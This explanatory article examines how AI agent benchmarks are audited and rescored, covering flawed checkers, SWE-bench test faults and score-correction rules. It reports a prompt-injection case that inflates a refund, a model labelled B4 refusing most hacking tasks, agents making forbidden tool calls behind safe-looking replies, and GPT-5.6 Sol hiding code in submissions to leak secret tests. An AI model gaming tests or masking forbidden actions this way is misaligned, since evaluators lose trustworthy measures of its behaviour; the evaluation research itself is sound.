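Five is a minimum. Three of the other tools crashed the researchers' own checker, and the 17 that appeared to be correct may still have faults, because the checker missed most of the faults that the team planted to test it. Four of the five faults had come up in earlier reading or code scans, so the checker mainly confirmed existing suspicions. The team reported its main findings to AgentDojo's maintainers on September 12 and the later ones on September 24.

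### When the attack changes only an amount

A relaxed check works only if the attacker wants something that the user's task doesn't require. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 90 cases in which the attacker tries to distort the task itself. In one case, the agent must refund a buyer for a damaged item. The refund authorized in the order record is $899.99, but the amount claimed in the buyer's evidence is $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so a check that counted every refund as an attack would be useless.

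The checker has to inspect the amount instead. For structured values such as prices or recipients, a program compares the logged tool call with the case's rule. For free text such as an email, a model judge receives only the relevant passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. The rule's wording also matters. If an agent refunded $950 as a compromise, a test for exactly $1,074.99 would miss the overpayment, while a test for anything above $899.99 would catch it.

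Human annotators agreed with 97.2% of the automatic judgments they reviewed, across both user tasks and attacks. This overall figure is weak evidence that the checker catches successful attacks when they are rare. With one defense, attacks that tried to change the agent's goal succeeded 2.4% of the time, so a checker that never reported a successful attack would still be right in 97.6% of those runs. To trust a low attack success rate, readers need to know what share of successful attacks the checker detected.

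If a harness recorded a crashed check as "no attack", as the CVE-Bench harness does, each crash on a successful attack would lower the attack rate and make the agent look safer. A defense that made checks crash more often would then seem to provide protection. On this benchmark, one defense that restricts tool use reduced the average attack rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. With 1,433 attacked runs per model, that is a difference of just over 20 runs per model, so a small number of misrecorded crashes could create or hide it.

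### When an agent refuses the test

A hacking evaluation can understate an agent's ability even if the checker works perfectly. AISI found this in its review of 6,390 transcripts. The models, which AISI doesn't name, date from February 2024 to May 2025. One of them, labelled B4, did little except refuse in at least 30% of its attempts.

In the scores, B4's refusals looked like failed hacking attempts because B4 usually typed them into the tool for submitting answers. The checker compared each refusal with the secret string and correctly marked it wrong. The scaffold then told the agent to continue, and it refused again. These runs went on for about 800 messages, and B4 used the submission tool some 60,000 times across its 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

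The reviewers first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks, then searched the whole collection for key phrases and runs of unusual length. They discovered how often B4 refused by looking at the unusually long runs. B5 refused in 10% of its attempts, but 31% of its transcripts contained a usage policy warning. Three other models started some tasks but eventually gave up, claiming that the task was impossible or telling the user what to do next.

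The effect of refusals on a score depends on how they are distributed across tasks and how the score is calculated. AISI mainly reported the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 10% of the attempts it doesn't refuse. If it refuses none of its ten attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If it refuses 30% of the time at random, each attempt has a 7% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%. On an easy task, random refusals would hardly matter, because at least one of the remaining attempts would almost certainly succeed. But if the model refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it can't score above 70%, however skilled it is.

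AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted, and that B4's true pass rate might be much higher. The reviewers checked only examples of the automated searches' results, and they didn't test whether different instructions or another scaffold would have stopped the refusals.

A refusal matters for safety because it may stop an ordinary user from misusing the model, but an attacker may find wording that the model doesn't refuse. Refusals can therefore support a claim that a model won't help with hacking, but not a claim that it lacks the skill.

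The second claim requires genuine attempts, usually more than ten. If an agent fails a task in ten genuine, independent attempts, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If it refused three of the ten, only seven attempts count, and that upper limit rises to 35%. If it refused all ten, the results are compatible with any level of skill.

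## What should happen to the scores after an audit?

An audit produces a list of wrong verdicts, faulty tasks and runs that nobody can classify. By then the old score is usually on a leaderboard or in a model announcement, and somebody has to decide what to do with it.

If the checker is at fault, the benchmark's maintainers can fix it and re-score the stored runs with the new version, without running the agents again. Re-scoring takes little compute, but it works only if the agents' instructions stay the same. If the maintainers rewrite a task, the stored runs are attempts at a different task, so the maintainers have to run the agents again.

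If no agent could have completed a task, the maintainers can remove it from every agent's total. The benchmark then covers less, so it needs a new version number, and nobody should compare the new scores with the old ones. Reporting both scores makes sense when people disagree about the right rule, or when some of the old runs no longer exist. The maintainers should retire the benchmark only for faults they can't repair, such as models having seen the answers in training.

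### Correcting one agent and not the other

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks. The checker passes 60 of A's runs and 58 of B's. Nobody reads B's runs, but A's developer reads A's 40 failed runs, finds 10 that deserved a pass, and announces a score of 70%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes recorded by the checker | 60 | 58 |
| Correct runs that it failed | 10 | 14 |
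| Runs that it passed without the work being done | 4 | 2 |
| Score after correcting only A's fails | 70% | 58% |
| Score after correcting both agents' fails | 70% | 72% |
| Score after correcting every verdict | 66% | 70% |

A's lead grows from two points to 12, although B did more of the tasks. Each correction that A's developer made was right. The lead is false because B's runs didn't get the same reading. This is easy to do by accident, since people are most curious about the failures of the best agent. (The CORE-Bench leaderboard has one hand-corrected score among 48 automatic ones.)

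Maintainers should treat each error as a fault in a task or a rule, and look for it in every agent's runs. If one agent's developer finds a wrong answer key for a task, the maintainers should re-score that task for all agents, including those that passed it. Fixing the checker's code does this automatically, while changing a verdict by hand helps only the agent concerned. If only people can judge the runs and there are too many to read, the maintainers can estimate every agent's corrected score from a sample.

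In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) corrected the scores of all ten agents by the same rules. The benchmark asks for exact figures from scanned US Treasury records, and a program checks whether each answer lies within an accepted range. After the run, the researchers narrowed eleven of the ranges. Changing a rule once the results are known is risky because they could choose the version that favors a preferred agent, but the narrower ranges changed none of the 2,100 verdicts.

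They also audited all 27 passes in which an agent reached a website outside the archive. In 13 of them, the agent had taken its figures from that website, so they changed those passes to failures. This lowered the pass rate across all attempts by only 0.6 percentage points. But each agent made 210 attempts, so if all 13 passes had come from one agent, its score would have been 6.2 points too high.

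The ranking also depended on how four of Grok 4.7's passes were treated. They gave figures that appeared in no tool result, but Tambi and colleagues let them stand because their grader checks only the number. Grok solved 38 attempts and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 35. Without the four passes, Grok would have had 34 and come last. The difference between these two agents is well within the margin of error, but anyone who wanted to know how often Grok actually read the answer would need to exclude those four passes.

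### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six software engineers examined each problem's statement and tests, and another team checked any fault they reported.

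The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required code details that the problem statement didn't specify. In 26, they tested functions that weren't in the statement, and the remaining seven had other faults. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem statement, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs.

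OpenAI's audit found flaws in 82 of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems (59.4%), but that rate doesn't necessarily hold for the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked those problems because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so they will be unusually common in a sample of failures. For the full set of 500, the audit establishes only that at least 82 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed, because it didn't cover the other 362. The selection also made overly lenient tests hard to find, since it excluded problems that o3 passed every time. Writing extra tests, as Yu and colleagues did, is a better way to find lenient tests.

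OpenAI could have removed the 82 problems and re-scored the rest. Its main reason for giving up on the benchmark was contamination, meaning that models had seen problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that isn't in the problem statement, and the model's reasoning mentions that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced official fixes or exact details of certain problems.

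A better checker could stop rewarding models for remembering such details, but it couldn't show which of the remaining passes came from memory. The case for retiring the benchmark is therefore reasonable, though OpenAI gives only examples of contamination and doesn't estimate how much it raised any model's score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it five months earlier as a harder successor built from code that models hadn't been trained on. The best score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

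The second audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task. It flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task.

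| | Tasks | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Judged flawed by the agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Judged flawed by the engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were flawed. These percentages describe the whole public set better than the 59.4% did for SWE-bench Verified, but nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. If the filter missed some flawed tasks, the true share is higher. Reviewing a random sample of the 445 would have shown roughly how many it missed. On the other hand, the engineers knew that every task they saw had already been flagged, which may have made them more willing to find fault. They also agreed with the agents on the category of fault in only 74% of cases.

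One task, from the OpenLibrary project, asks the agent to write table-of-contents entries as text. The instructions give the exact format, with one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. The maintainers could change the test to one space and re-score the stored runs. If they changed the instructions to two spaces instead, every agent would have to attempt the task again. Changing the test would also turn any pass that relied on two spaces into a fail, which is right because that agent didn't follow the instructions.

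OpenAI's totals aren't enough to correct a model's score, because they don't show how many of its passes were on flawed tasks. A model that scored 80.3% passed 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers judged 249 tasks flawed, which leaves 482, so at least 105 of the passes were on flawed tasks. If the model passed all 249 flawed tasks, its score on the rest is 338/482, or 70%. If it passed only 105 of them, its score on the rest is 100%.

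Models can pass so many flawed tasks because OpenAI labels tasks "broken" when their tests are too lenient, as well as when they are impossible. The engineers chose insufficient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Removing tasks with lenient tests could lower a model's score, while removing tasks with overly strict tests would usually raise it.

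Retiring a benchmark also breaks the comparison with earlier results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, in its coding index in mid-June, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

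Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, so OpenAI had a commercial interest in having the benchmark dropped. Even so, the two-space test is wrong. But we can't tell from the index how much of Codex's rise came from removing faulty grading, because the tasks changed at the same time. Re-scoring the old runs on the sound tasks would have separated the two effects.

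### One set of runs, three scores

People who agree on what happened in a run can still disagree on how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to a day. METR usually reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with this scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

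| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The standard rule measures how often the model succeeds by permitted means, but it can underestimate the model's skill, as it did on Cybench. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a pass by any means, including some that won't exist outside the test. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on comparable ones. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a long time horizon, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

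The rule also affects the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour estimate about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The estimate of over 270 hours would suggest a very different order.

METR was right to publish all three estimates and to say which rule was its standard one, because readers can then see that nobody picked the rule to suit the result. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. It instead bases its conclusion that Sol is not far ahead of other models on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. Reading the transcripts again wouldn't narrow the range much, since they show that the model cheated but not whether it could have succeeded honestly. Finding out would require new runs with the loopholes closed.

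### What outsiders need in order to re-score

Outsiders can test a different rule only if the evaluators kept the runs and published enough about them.

| What to publish | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|
| Instructions, answer key and version of the environment | To establish what the task required |
| Full transcript, with tool results and screenshots | To judge what the agent did |
| Files the agent made and the final state of the environment | To run a corrected checker on them |
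| Checker code and version, or a judge's model and prompt | To reproduce the old verdicts before changing the rule |
| The verdict on each run | To recalculate scores without certain tasks |
| Excluded runs and tasks, with reasons | To check that the exclusions treated all agents alike |
| Numbers of attempted, scored, unscored, failed and retried runs | To reconstruct the denominator |

Few projects publish even the last item. In May 2026, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, reported on the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None gave the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score. Nine recorded these runs somewhere else, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and 11 absorbed them into the score. (The numbers add up to 51 because one repository appears twice, with two ways of scoring.)

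The finding covers what the April 2026 versions of the software report by default, so a team could still publish the counts itself. It may also be unfair to Inspect, one of the 50 repositories, whose summary includes a count of unscored results. Masters and colleagues are promoting their own format for run records, and they chose the repositories by category, not at random.

They also found 37 cases in which two programs or conventions gave different results for comparable evidence. Some of these concern cost or running time. To measure the effect on success rates, they applied different scoring rules to the same stored results:

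| Benchmark | Rules compared | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science questions | Ways of extracting the answer | 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp, web searches | Fixed rules and model judges | 4.2 points |
| tau-bench | Final database state and the agent's tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-bench | Better than the median competitor and good enough for a gold medal | 20.9 points |

On MLE-bench, 34.2% of the submissions beat the median and 13.3% earned gold. This is the largest difference, but it isn't a grading error, since both figures can be correct. The tau-bench result is more worrying because the choice of rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a test that people read as a single measure of success.

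Stored records also let people ask questions that the original evaluators didn't. The records published with GAP, a safety benchmark, show whether each agent's written reply was safe and which tools the agent called. Among 4,855 replies that counted as safe, Masters and colleagues found 1,002 (20.6%) in which the agent had also made a forbidden tool call. In 997 of these, the agent had openly refused the request in the reply.

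In a second audit from May 2026, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) rated each paper from 0 to 1 on what it discloses about the benchmark and its grader, the agent's setup, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. None identified its software environment by a digest, a code that changes whenever the contents change. Some gave a version label, but the label's owner can later attach it to different contents.

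Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the extra category for the agent's setup lowers the agent papers' average, but by their own numbers the average without it would be 0.36, which contradicts this. The larger gaps are in cost and in identifying the exact benchmark version. They call the audit a pilot because only one person did the scoring and a second could reasonably have changed two or three ratings. The scale also doesn't require transcripts, so a paper could get full marks even if outsiders couldn't re-score a single run.

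### Cost, privacy and leaked answers

Storage space is rarely a good reason to discard records. In the collection that Masters and colleagues released, 1,980 tau-bench runs take up 180 megabytes, and even detailed records of systems with several agents average about 4 megabytes per run. At 4 megabytes each, the 2,100 attempts on TreasuryQA Bench, which cost $3,218 in model fees, would take up 8.4 gigabytes. Screenshots and large output files need more space, but the time needed to check the records for material that the evaluators may not publish is usually a bigger burden than storage.

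Transcripts can include personal data, passwords and licensed documents, as well as material that belongs to the model's developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and saw the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it was published. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information. While the transcripts remain confidential, outsiders have to trust METR's decisions about which runs involved cheating, and all three estimates depend on those decisions.

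Answers are the hardest thing to protect. A passing transcript normally contains the correct answer, so withholding the answer key achieves little. Once the answers are public, agents can find them online and developers may train on them. OpenAI recommends protecting benchmark files with a password and adding canary strings, unusual markers that help developers filter the files out of their training data. The markers work only if developers filter for them.

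Tambi and colleagues published three of their 70 tasks with answers and kept the rest private. They report that regrading all the stored replies gives the same 2,100 verdicts, which shows that the grading program is consistent but not that the answer keys are right. Nobody outside the team can check the keys for the other 67 tasks or prove that a verdict on those tasks is wrong.

Much of this conflict goes away if evaluators don't release everything at once. If they replace task names with numbers, they can publish the counts, exclusions, checker version and individual verdicts immediately without giving away any answers. Independent auditors can see the full records under a confidentiality agreement. When maintainers retire a benchmark, they can release the transcripts too, unless privacy or licensing forbids it or a newer benchmark reuses the tasks. Masters and colleagues propose a format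 that shows which parts of a record are missing and why. For SWE-bench Pro, a list of the flawed tasks and one verdict per task would be enough to work out where the best model's score belongs between 70% and 100%.
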